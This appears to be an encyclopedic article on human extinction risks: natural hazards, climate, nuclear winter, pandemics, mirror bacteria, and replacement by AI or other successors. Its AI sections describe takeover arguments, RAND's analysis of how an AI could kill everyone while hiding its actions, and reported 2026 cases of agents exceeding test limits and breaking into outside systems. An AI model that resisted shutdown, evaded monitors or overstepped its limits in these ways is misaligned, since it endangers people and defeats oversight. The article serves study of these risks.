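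These figures are the chance of surviving if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. Calculating the chance that the risk is that high would also require an estimate of how plausible each level of risk was before looking at the record. The bounds also depend on the date chosen for the start of humanity.

| Start of the record | Length | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in a million chance |
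|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is slightly different because its record starts with the genus *Homo*, so the replacement of a species by its own descendants counts as survival. Earlier species of *Homo* have disappeared, but the genus survives because at least one of them had descendants. The row therefore puts an upper limit on the risk that the whole line would end, which is closer to final extinction than to the end of one species.

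### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

One objection to inferring a low natural extinction rate from humanity's long survival is that no one could ever find that their own species had died out. Even if natural extinction were common, the few species like *Homo sapiens* that lasted long enough to study fossils would all have a long record of survival. Humans might be one of those lucky few.

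Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to produce observers, meaning beings able to study their own past. In the simplest model, observers arise through a single chance event that is equally likely in any year. If the risk of extinction were high, the species that produced observers would mostly be those that did so early, before they died out, and their observers would look back on a short past. For example, if observers usually took a million years to arise but extinction usually came within a thousand, the few species that produced observers would typically do so after only about a thousand years. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low risk. Correcting for the bias in this model raises the strictest bound by a factor of only about 1.2, and the looser bound of 1 in 87,000 by a factor of less than two.

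The objection does succeed in another model, in which observers cannot arise until a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years has passed. Anyone able to ask about the risk of extinction would then have a long past, however high the risk had been, and could learn almost nothing about it from the length of that past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible because chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural change. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that the timing could have been different, although painting and toolmaking require much less scientific knowledge than dating fossils.

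The more convincing reply uses evidence that does not depend on human survival. The extinction of some other mammal millions of years ago would rarely have prevented humans from evolving, so the fossil record of mammals should be much less biased. One of the higher estimates from that record is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Mass extinctions are rarer and happen about once every 30 million years, even on a generous count.

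Large eruptions may happen once every 17,000 years, which is several times more often than the 1 in 87,000 bound would allow if each one caused extinction. Most of them therefore probably don't come close to killing everyone, which fits the later evidence about Toba.

The bound applies only to dangers that have not become more severe over human history. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound ignores how natural hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also recognise this problem. A small asteroid impact could look like a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, and air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The natural rate still gives a baseline for such cases. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each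 year would have to believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous.

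## Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics

Humanity's long record of surviving natural disasters is little help in estimating the risk from dangers that people created only recently. No earlier generation released carbon this fast, owned thousands of nuclear weapons or could redesign a virus. Evidence about these dangers comes mostly from computer models, laboratory experiments and smaller disasters of the same kind.

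The claims that such a threat could kill a very large number of people, end civilisation or end the species are easy to confuse. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests a threshold for the first, calling a risk globally catastrophic if it could kill a quarter of the world's population and severely disrupt systems such as the food supply. A quarter of humanity is now about two billion people. Their deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but about six billion people would still be alive.

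### How much warming to expect

The world is already about 1.4 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. The table gives two sets of projections for 2100, both from late 2026. The first is from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The second is from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which assesses governments' policies and promises.

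| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1 °C | 1.9 to 2.1 °C, depending on which targets count |

These are central estimates. Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is 2.2 to 3.4 °C, so warming could pass 3 °C this century even if no government weakened its policies. Temperatures would also keep rising after 2100.

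Part of the uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimates that doubling its concentration would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues point out that very high values are more probable than very low ones, and warn that many models leave out feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, which releases more greenhouse gas.

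One model produced a much larger jump, with another 8 °C of warming when the low clouds that shade large areas of ocean broke up at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the modellers stressed how uncertain this was. Reaching that concentration would also take a great deal of carbon. It is more than two doublings of the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million, while warming of 2.7 °C corresponds to not much more than one.

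### The limits of human heat tolerance

A warmer climate can kill people most directly through heat. In hot weather the body cools itself mainly by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates. Researchers therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can cool the air to. It is far below the ordinary temperature in dry air and equal to it at 100% humidity.

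Human skin is normally about 35 °C. If the wet-bulb temperature reaches that, even a healthy adult resting in the shade can't shed heat and eventually dies of overheating. The climate scientists Sherwood and Huber proposed six hours at 35 °C as the limit of survival. They estimated that the Earth would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before any place exceeded the limit every year. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites later models with a more realistic ocean, in which the Persian Gulf and South Asia occasionally exceed the limit at 3 to 4 °C of warming.

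Many people would die at lower temperatures. In some climate-chamber experiments, core temperature began to climb at a wet-bulb temperature of only 30 to 31 °C (*Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*). *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* modelled six hours of exposure for different ages and levels of humidity. In very humid shade, the wet-bulb limit was only about 1 °C below the traditional one. In very hot, dry air, it fell to between 25.8 and 31.3 °C for young adults and between 21.9 and 27.8 °C for older ones. At 10% humidity, an older person in the shade would not survive six hours at air temperatures above about 46 °C, compared with 60 °C under the traditional limit.

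Real heatwaves also kill below the traditional limit. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died in Europe in 2003 and in Russia in 2010 at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the recent impacts of climate change.

There is strong evidence that warming can kill very many people. Kemp and colleagues estimate that, if emissions and population growth are fairly high, about two billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

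Deadly humid heat is weak evidence that climate change could cause extinction. The survival limits apply to people who cannot cool down, and extreme humid heat occurs in spells and in particular regions. Heat could kill everyone directly only if it became lethal in Siberia, Patagonia and the high Andes as well as in the Persian Gulf, which is far beyond the projections for this century.

### Why a runaway greenhouse is unlikely

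Runaway warming, the last of Bostrom's bangs, would leave no cool regions. It is a different process from ordinary global warming, however severe.

A planet's temperature normally stabilises because a warmer surface radiates more heat to space. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe, and gives off nearly the same amount as infrared radiation. If carbon dioxide blocks some of that radiation, the surface warms until the outgoing heat balances the incoming sunlight again.

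Water vapour can stop this mechanism from working. Warmer air holds more vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. If the atmosphere became hot and moist enough, almost no radiation from the surface could escape directly, and the heat leaving the planet would level off at roughly 280 to 300 watts per square metre. If the planet absorbed more sunlight than that, it would keep heating up until its oceans had evaporated. Many scientists think this happened on Venus, which receives almost twice as much sunlight as the Earth.

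Greenhouse gases alone are unlikely to push the Earth over this threshold because they do little to increase the sunlight it absorbs. They raise the temperature at which incoming and outgoing energy balance, perhaps disastrously, but the two can still balance. The Sun is a more certain cause, since it is slowly growing brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years.

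Past climates support this reasoning. Kemp and colleagues note that by the 22nd century, the IPCC's worst scenarios would bring back temperatures last seen about 50 million years ago. The oceans did not boil away then, and mammals survived the heat. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Sun was slightly dimmer and the present change is much faster. Clouds are the main remaining doubt, since losing many of them would make the planet darker, so it would absorb more sunlight. The "Hothouse Earth" that some researchers fear is less extreme than boiling oceans. In that outcome, feedbacks carry the climate into a much hotter state that people cannot reverse.

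### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases of climate change and so cannot say how likely those cases are. They do not claim that climate change will probably cause human extinction, and they give no probability for it. They use 3 °C of warming by 2100 as the threshold for extreme climate change, partly because feedbacks could make it impossible to stop warming at that level.

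Kemp and colleagues cite an analysis of the text of IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3 °C or more received less coverage than its likelihood warranted. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9% discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict. The closest attempts to examine extinction itself were popular science books. Kemp and colleagues blame this neglect partly on the international targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, which drew research towards lower temperatures, and partly on scientists' reluctance to seem alarmist.

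Their second complaint is that most studies consider one harm at a time. A cyclone that knocks out the power supply may kill relatively few people, but a heatwave a week later could kill many more because no one has air conditioning. Harvests can also fail in several regions at once. The annual chance that the four regions growing most of the world's maize all lose more than a tenth of their production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Countries that could normally import food from each other might all be short at the same time, and some might ban exports.

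Responses to climate change can add new dangers. Governments might spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which could offset much of the warming for as long as the spraying continued. If a war or an economic collapse interrupted it, the warming it had offset would return abruptly. Spraying might therefore improve the typical outcome but could make the worst outcome worse.

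Some climate researchers, including Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie, rejected the claim of neglect. They objected that the literature already relies heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios, and that overstating catastrophe also does harm. Kemp and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that the highest IPCC pathway was the closest match to total emissions so far, but that cheaper renewable energy and new policies might change that.

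The 2026 projections support the critics on emissions, since the central estimates of warming under current policies are below 3 °C. There is still a case for studying higher temperatures, because the upper end of Climate Action Tracker's range is 3.4 °C. Both sides could also be partly right about the literature. Many studies model the effects of very high emissions on crops or coastlines, but few examine how those effects could lead to war, migration or the failure of states.

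ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Their view is compatible with most of *Climate Endgame*, which mainly concerns indirect effects. The lack of research on those effects is a good reason to study them, but it is not evidence that extinction is likely.

### Sole cause or contributor

Drought and failed harvests could worsen a dispute between two nuclear powers and lead to war. Most of the victims would die from the bombs or the famine afterwards, but the war might not have happened without the drought. An estimate that counted only deaths caused directly by the climate would leave these deaths out.

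To take invented figures, if warming raised the chance of a large nuclear war this century from 10% to 12%, and one such war in a thousand ended the species, warming would add 2 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. The extra two percentage points would greatly increase expected deaths, since such a war might kill billions, but they would add little to the risk of extinction unless the war was likely to kill everyone. Warming can therefore make a large indirect contribution to that risk only if some other threat, or several disasters together, could kill everyone.

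Climate change could also make a disaster harder to survive. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. A country with poor soils and unreliable rain may manage while it can buy fertiliser and grain abroad. If nuclear war or a pandemic stopped that trade, the poor soils and unreliable rain might prevent its people from recovering.

The evidence that climate change could cause civilisation to collapse is suggestive but hard to interpret. Researchers have linked fairly small regional changes in climate to the collapse of several earlier societies. Modern societies can move food around the world, which protects them from local failures, but their close connections can also spread crises, as in the financial crash of 2007 and 2008. Scholars still disagree about whether warming could cause civilisation to collapse worldwide. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a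 review by Kareiva and Carranza, who thought civilisation would survive the loss of species unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity happened.

### How nuclear war could cause a famine

The blasts, fires and radiation of a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the soot from the fires might kill far more. Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher. Some of the soot may rise above the clouds and, like the debris from a large asteroid, shade the whole world for years.

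This theory, known as nuclear winter, attracted wide public attention in 1983. Harvests can fail even if summer temperatures stay above freezing, because a few degrees of cooling can shorten the growing season enough that grain never ripens. Crops also get less light and rain.

Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people might starve after a nuclear war. They used a climate model to simulate six possible wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, then entered the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. They calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year if international food trade had stopped, and counted everyone else as dead.

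Calories from the world's crops fell by about 7% in the smallest war and by about 90% within four years in the largest, between the United States and Russia. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the death toll at more than two billion for a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion for one between the United States and Russia.

Those totals depend on how people respond as well as on the weather. Continued trade or a switch to hardier crops might save many lives. But the models include little of the disorder that would follow, such as fighting over food or the loss of fuel and fertiliser.

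The biggest scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. That depends on how much material burns, how much of it turns to soot, and how much of the soot rises too high for rain to wash out. Reisner and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in more detail. They found that less soot formed and less of it spread, so the cooling was much milder. Researchers who expect a nuclear winter replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city.

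No one can test this directly. The cities that burned in the Second World War did so before satellites could track the smoke. Large forest fires have sent some smoke to great heights, but they burn different fuel from cities. If Reisner and colleagues are right, the famine might be far smaller than Xia and colleagues estimated, though the war would still be among the worst events in history.

Even the higher estimate falls well short of extinction. If five billion people died, about three billion would remain, far more than any plausible minimum viable population. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, Australia could still feed its population. The United States and Russia held about 11,100 of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads in 2023, so a war involving most of the world's weapons would probably resemble this one. The world total peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s.

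A full-scale war would destroy the governments and industry of the countries that fought it, and a worldwide famine could bring down many others. It is harder to say whether civilisation would recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with the next threat.

### Why natural diseases rarely end a species

Disease has killed a larger share of some populations than any war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. They helped to destroy whole societies, but Indigenous peoples survived. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and most institutions kept functioning.

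A disease that spreads from person to person runs short of people to infect, because more and more of each patient's contacts have already caught it. In the simplest mathematical model, the disease dies out before reaching everyone, and the share who escape infection, *s*, satisfies *s* = exp(−*R*(1 − *s*)), where *R* is the number of people each patient would infect in a population with no immunity. If *R* = 3, about 6% escape. In a population of eight billion, roughly 480 million people would survive even if the disease killed everyone who caught it.

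For *R* = 10, the model predicts only about 360,000 survivors, but it assumes that everyone mixes at random. In reality, some people live on remote islands, others would isolate themselves, and a few usually have some inherited resistance. A germ that kills its victims quickly also has less time to spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

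Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. But a fungus that attacks amphibians has probably wiped out dozens of species. It also lives on hardier animals that it does not kill, so it persists as its more vulnerable victims become rare. A disease that could persist in other species in this way would be much more dangerous to humans than one that depended on them to survive.

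### What deliberate design could change

Evolution favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone who designed a pathogen as a weapon could give it properties that rarely occur together in nature and release it in many places at once. As biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use, smaller groups may be able to attempt this.

Gopal and colleagues (2023) describe two ways such an attack might bring down civilisation. In the "wildfire" scenario, a disease spreads so fast and frightens people so much that essential workers stay at home, and supplies of food, water and power fail. This might cause collapse without the disease infecting everyone. In the "stealth" scenario, an infection spreads to most of humanity before anyone notices, because its symptoms take a long time to appear. This weakens one of the main protections against extinction, since people have no reason to isolate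 themselves from a disease they don't know about.

An attacker would also need to want human extinction, and very few people do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came close, since it hoped to kill everyone except several thousand of its own members. In the 1990s it tried to make an anthrax weapon and killed people with nerve gas. States have run much larger biological weapons programmes, but a weapon that might kill its owner's population has little military use. An international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans all biological weapons.

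Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ enormously. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the chance of complete extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", while Ord put the risk over the coming century at 1 in 30. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Ord's covers existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction. Neither is based on much data, because no one has ever released a pathogen of this kind. There is good reason to think that an engineered pandemic could kill a great many people, but the argument that it could cause human extinction depends on what future technology might allow.

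### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make "mirror bacteria", called for a halt to efforts to create them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form for its proteins and the same form for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for both.

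Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly to it. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists warned that it could spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, a risk they called "of unprecedented scope and scale".

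If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, the bacteria would not need human hosts, so they would not die out as people became scarce, and isolation from other people would offer little protection. They could also destroy crops and the ecosystems that survivors depended on. Mirror life would therefore be a more plausible cause of extinction than a virus that spreads only between people.

The argument is still theoretical, as no one has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least ten years. It is uncertain whether one could find enough food where most molecules have the opposite form, although some nutrients are the same in both forms. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, most researchers agreed that no one should build a living mirror cell, but many wanted to protect research on single mirror molecules, which could be used in longer-lasting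 medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

Mirror bacteria, like artificial intelligences, could outlast the people who made them. A virus that infected only humans would disappear with its last victim, but mirror bacteria might go on growing in the soil for millions of years. They would still not be successors in the sense that matters here, because they would have no minds and would preserve nothing of human culture. If they killed every human, the result would be final extinction, just as if an asteroid had killed everyone, even though the bacteria came from a laboratory.

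## How engineered or artificial successors could replace humans

Successors might replace humans by force, by gradually taking over the work of society, or by outcompeting them. People might also choose to be replaced, or alter their descendants until those descendants were a new species. These routes can overlap. For example, machines that already ran most of the economy would have less left to seize by force. But each route needs different conditions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

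### Takeover by misaligned AI

In the most widely discussed route, people build a misaligned AI more capable than themselves, and it takes control of the world to pursue its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

The second premise does not require an AI to hate anyone. A machine whose goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers and electricity, and none if someone switched it off. An AI could therefore have a reason, whatever its final goal, to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict over both, because resources are scarce and people plan to keep AI under control.

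They describe four ways in which humanity could survive. A takeover would need all four to fail.

| How humanity survives | Why this might fail |
|---|---|
| Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Investment is huge, progress has been fast, and AI systems could help to improve AI |
| Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, though each country or company could gain by continuing |
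| Powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to spare humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control give them reasons for conflict |
| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to reliability |

To prevent a takeover, scientific barriers would have to stop AI progress at a fairly low level of capability. Cappelen and colleagues note that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so a ban that lasted only a century would only postpone the danger.

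The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the machines' goals would be harmful. No one knows what goals a future system would have, but developers train it, test it and change it over many versions, so they might discover harmful goals while the system was still weak enough to correct. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the four survival stories are speculative too, and that anyone who dismisses the risk should explain which of them will save humanity. This is a good answer to anyone certain of survival, but it does not show that the goals would be harmful.

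Even a successful takeover might not kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" to mean extinction, near-extinction, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Whether an AI could kill every human is a separate question that depends partly on what is physically possible.

### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the US research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation does not count as extinction in the study. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, explains that he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

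The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that an AI probably could not end the species with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and their fires would send less debris into the atmosphere than the dinosaur-killing asteroid did. This fits the famine models, in which billions of people survive even the largest war.

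Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, which the team considered the main obstacle.

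Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause human extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. An AI would have to arrange production on that scale without international monitors stopping it.

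The team therefore found extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. None of its scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) likewise reports that the danger depended on an AI with a destructive purpose, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
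- control of the physical systems that could do the killing, such as chemical plants or weapons;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to go on killing after society had collapsed.

If the team is right that an AI could not kill everyone unless it could operate without human support, then an AI that caused human extinction would probably outlast humanity, at least for a while.

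In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, rejected the team's conclusion. It objected that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods humans had thought of. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone they conquer. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people. Once an AI had control, the group argued, it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction and use some people against others.

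The example supports the claim that taking control may require far fewer deaths than extinction would, but it gives less reason to expect extinction afterwards. Human conquerors have needed the people they conquered to grow food, work in factories and pay taxes. An AI that did not need human workers would lack that reason to keep people alive, but it would still need a reason to kill them. In a comment on the reply, one reader asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, and the answer was again that control would make killing easy. RAND's findings therefore still apply to an AI that tries to kill everyone before it has control, while the Observatory's argument concerns what might happen after a takeover.

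### The evidence from AI systems

By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, could do software work that takes skilled people many hours. Their developers were using them to help build the next generation. This supports the claim that AI could speed up its own improvement, though people still set the direction of the research.

AI companies have also documented agents acting without authorisation. In several cases during 2026, agents exceeded the limits of a test and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Vermeer had already noted in Scientific American that developers had observed a capacity for scheming and deception in AI. Such incidents are direct evidence that capable systems can act in ways their makers did not intend, and that the barriers around them can fail.

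These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Breaking into a computer network is far easier than controlling chemical plants, spreading a disease to remote islands or running power stations without people. The companies could also stop the agents and change them. None of the disclosures described an AI trying to kill humanity, although an AI without that aim could still harm people because they were in the way of a task. The incidents make the early steps of a takeover more credible than they were a few years ago, but have little bearing on whether an AI could complete the later ones.

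Some researchers think the whole discussion is poorly founded. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) closely read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find their unstated assumptions. Many papers described AI as a rival to humans, or linked the loss of control to the moment when machines became conscious or self-aware. One predicted that machines would develop motives once they understood that they could die. Few papers considered the infrastructure that AI depends on, the companies that own it, or how governments and the public might respond. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people are building AI into society now.

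Their criticism about consciousness does not affect the main argument for takeover, which requires only goals and abilities. The criticism about infrastructure is more damaging, because any account of machines replacing humans has to explain who would repair the power lines and make the chips. This is much the same problem as the last requirement on Vermeer's list. The review's literature search dates from September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and excluded the books and online essays in which much of the debate has taken place. The 2025 paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds that academics have examined the critics' arguments much less than the media have reported them.

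### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation without the power-seeking AI that takeover stories usually involve, even if each AI system did what its users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, states and cultures serve human interests, however imperfectly. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or refuse to buy a product. They also influence them unintentionally, because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may be more important, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

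In the United States, people earn about 60% of national income by working, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses earn much of their money by making what people want. If AI did the same work better and more cheaply, businesses that kept human workers would lose customers to those that did not. Wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people need. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete, so years of rising pay would be poor evidence that the process was harmless.

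Governments depend on people too. Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and their rulers often face less pressure to share power. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police could ignore its people even more easily.

Culture has a similar limit, because beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities. If machines could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive while doing humans much greater harm.

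Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic necessities. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers might stop making food or medicine for customers who could not pay. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from workers being displaced to people being unable to afford to survive. It concludes that, because no single machine or event would be responsible, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society uses AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

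Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could be hard to stop, even if people noticed it or governments tried to restrain the economy, because a remedy in one area can weaken people in another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. People could buy food again, but they would depend on the government for nearly everything, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

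The reply shows only why these remedies might fail. While they still had power, voters who saw the danger early could secure legal claims on the wealth that AI produced. The step from powerlessness to extinction is also less well supported than the earlier steps. If the economy became a hundred times larger, keeping several billion people alive would take only a small part of it. Extinction would require humanity to lose almost all its property and political influence, and the machines or their owners to be unwilling to spare that small part.

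*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption, which it finds in both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh: that AI will keep progressing without interruption while human society becomes unstable. AI companies need customers, investors, electricity and working governments. If mass unemployment or political disorder disrupted these, progress might stall before machines could run an economy alone. Humans might then suffer a severe crisis but regain their influence. The gradual route therefore requires machines to become self-sufficient before the damage they cause interrupts their development.

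### Competition from minds that copy themselves faster

In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom gave an eleven-step argument for the main whimper he described, in which digital minds that give up what people value outcompete the rest. He called the argument a suggestive narrative, not a proof. He began by warning that evolution need not lead to richer or more complex beings, even though it once led from simple organisms to humans.

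Humans evolve slowly because each generation takes at least about fifteen years, while a digital mind could copy itself quickly and redesign itself without waiting for natural selection. Bostrom calls minds that still spend some of their resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists".

The next steps depend on what it means to be outcompeted. Suppose hobbyists start with half of all wealth and increase it by 1% a year, while their rivals increase theirs by 2%. After 500 years, the hobbyists would be about 145 times richer than before but would own less than 1% of the total. Bostrom thinks competition could stop at this loss of relative wealth if the law protected property almost perfectly. Without such protection, the rivals could take what the hobbyists owned, and the hobbyists would die out.

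Bostrom argued that a society could save its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then grow more slowly than a society without the tax, which would eventually outcompete it. The tax would therefore work only if a single authority could impose it everywhere, and Bostrom thought it an open question whether one would ever form. Such an authority could be a democratic world government rather than a dictatorship.

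Bostrom was writing about competition among posthuman minds, but biological humans would be even worse off than the digital hobbyists. Humans need food, sleep and years of education, and they cannot copy themselves. To replace humans, digital minds would have to reproduce using few resources, compete with humans for those resources and escape any law that protected slower beings.

The most doubtful step is the claim that what people value would be a handicap. Bostrom himself noted that play evolved because it helped animals survive, so some valuable activities might be useful to digital minds too. It is also unclear how much these minds would evolve. Natural selection needs variation, but a digital mind could copy itself exactly and check the copies for errors. Competing designs could still supply variation, but minds that cared about their own values would have good reason to keep those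 values from drifting.

### Replacement by choice

Humans could also be succeeded peacefully if they uploaded their minds, or if they stopped having children while machines kept running. Uploading would require technology that could record a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, and nearly everyone would have to want to use it. Giving up having children needs no new medical technology, but it would lead to succession only if people had first built machines that could sustain themselves. In both cases, anyone who refused would also have to die without leaving descendants.

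That last condition is the hardest to meet. If eight billion people had so few children that their numbers halved every generation, while another million had enough to double theirs, the two groups would have roughly swapped sizes after thirteen generations, or about 400 years. This assumes that children follow their parents' example, which they often do not, but the people most likely to refuse extinction are also the most likely to have large families.

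Bostrom considered it unlikely that everyone would decide to stop reproducing, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes. He took more seriously the possibility that the first person to upload their mind to a computer would take over. He called this kind of outcome a "shriek", meaning that some form of posthumanity is reached but it realizes only a small part of what is possible and desirable. The upload would be a successor to humans, but most people would have had no choice about it.

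Competition could also make the choice to upload less free than it seemed. If uploads worked faster and cost less to keep alive, people with biological bodies might struggle to earn a living. Parents might upload for their jobs and then have no biological children. Each decision would be voluntary, though many people might have preferred a world in which no one had to make it. Humans could be replaced this way even if not everyone wanted it, but only if the pressure reached every community, including those that had withdrawn from the modern economy.

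### Heritable genetic change

The genetic route would begin in fertility clinics, where doctors would make heritable changes to embryos, or to the eggs and sperm that form them. If altered people then had children mainly with each other, their genes could gradually diverge from everyone else's until the two groups could no longer interbreed. *Homo sapiens* would end when the last unaltered group died out, or when the altered group had absorbed it.

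*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposed an international treaty to prevent this, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Governments that joined would have to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cell that had undergone intentional heritable modification. No government could exempt itself from part of the treaty, and an international body would monitor compliance.

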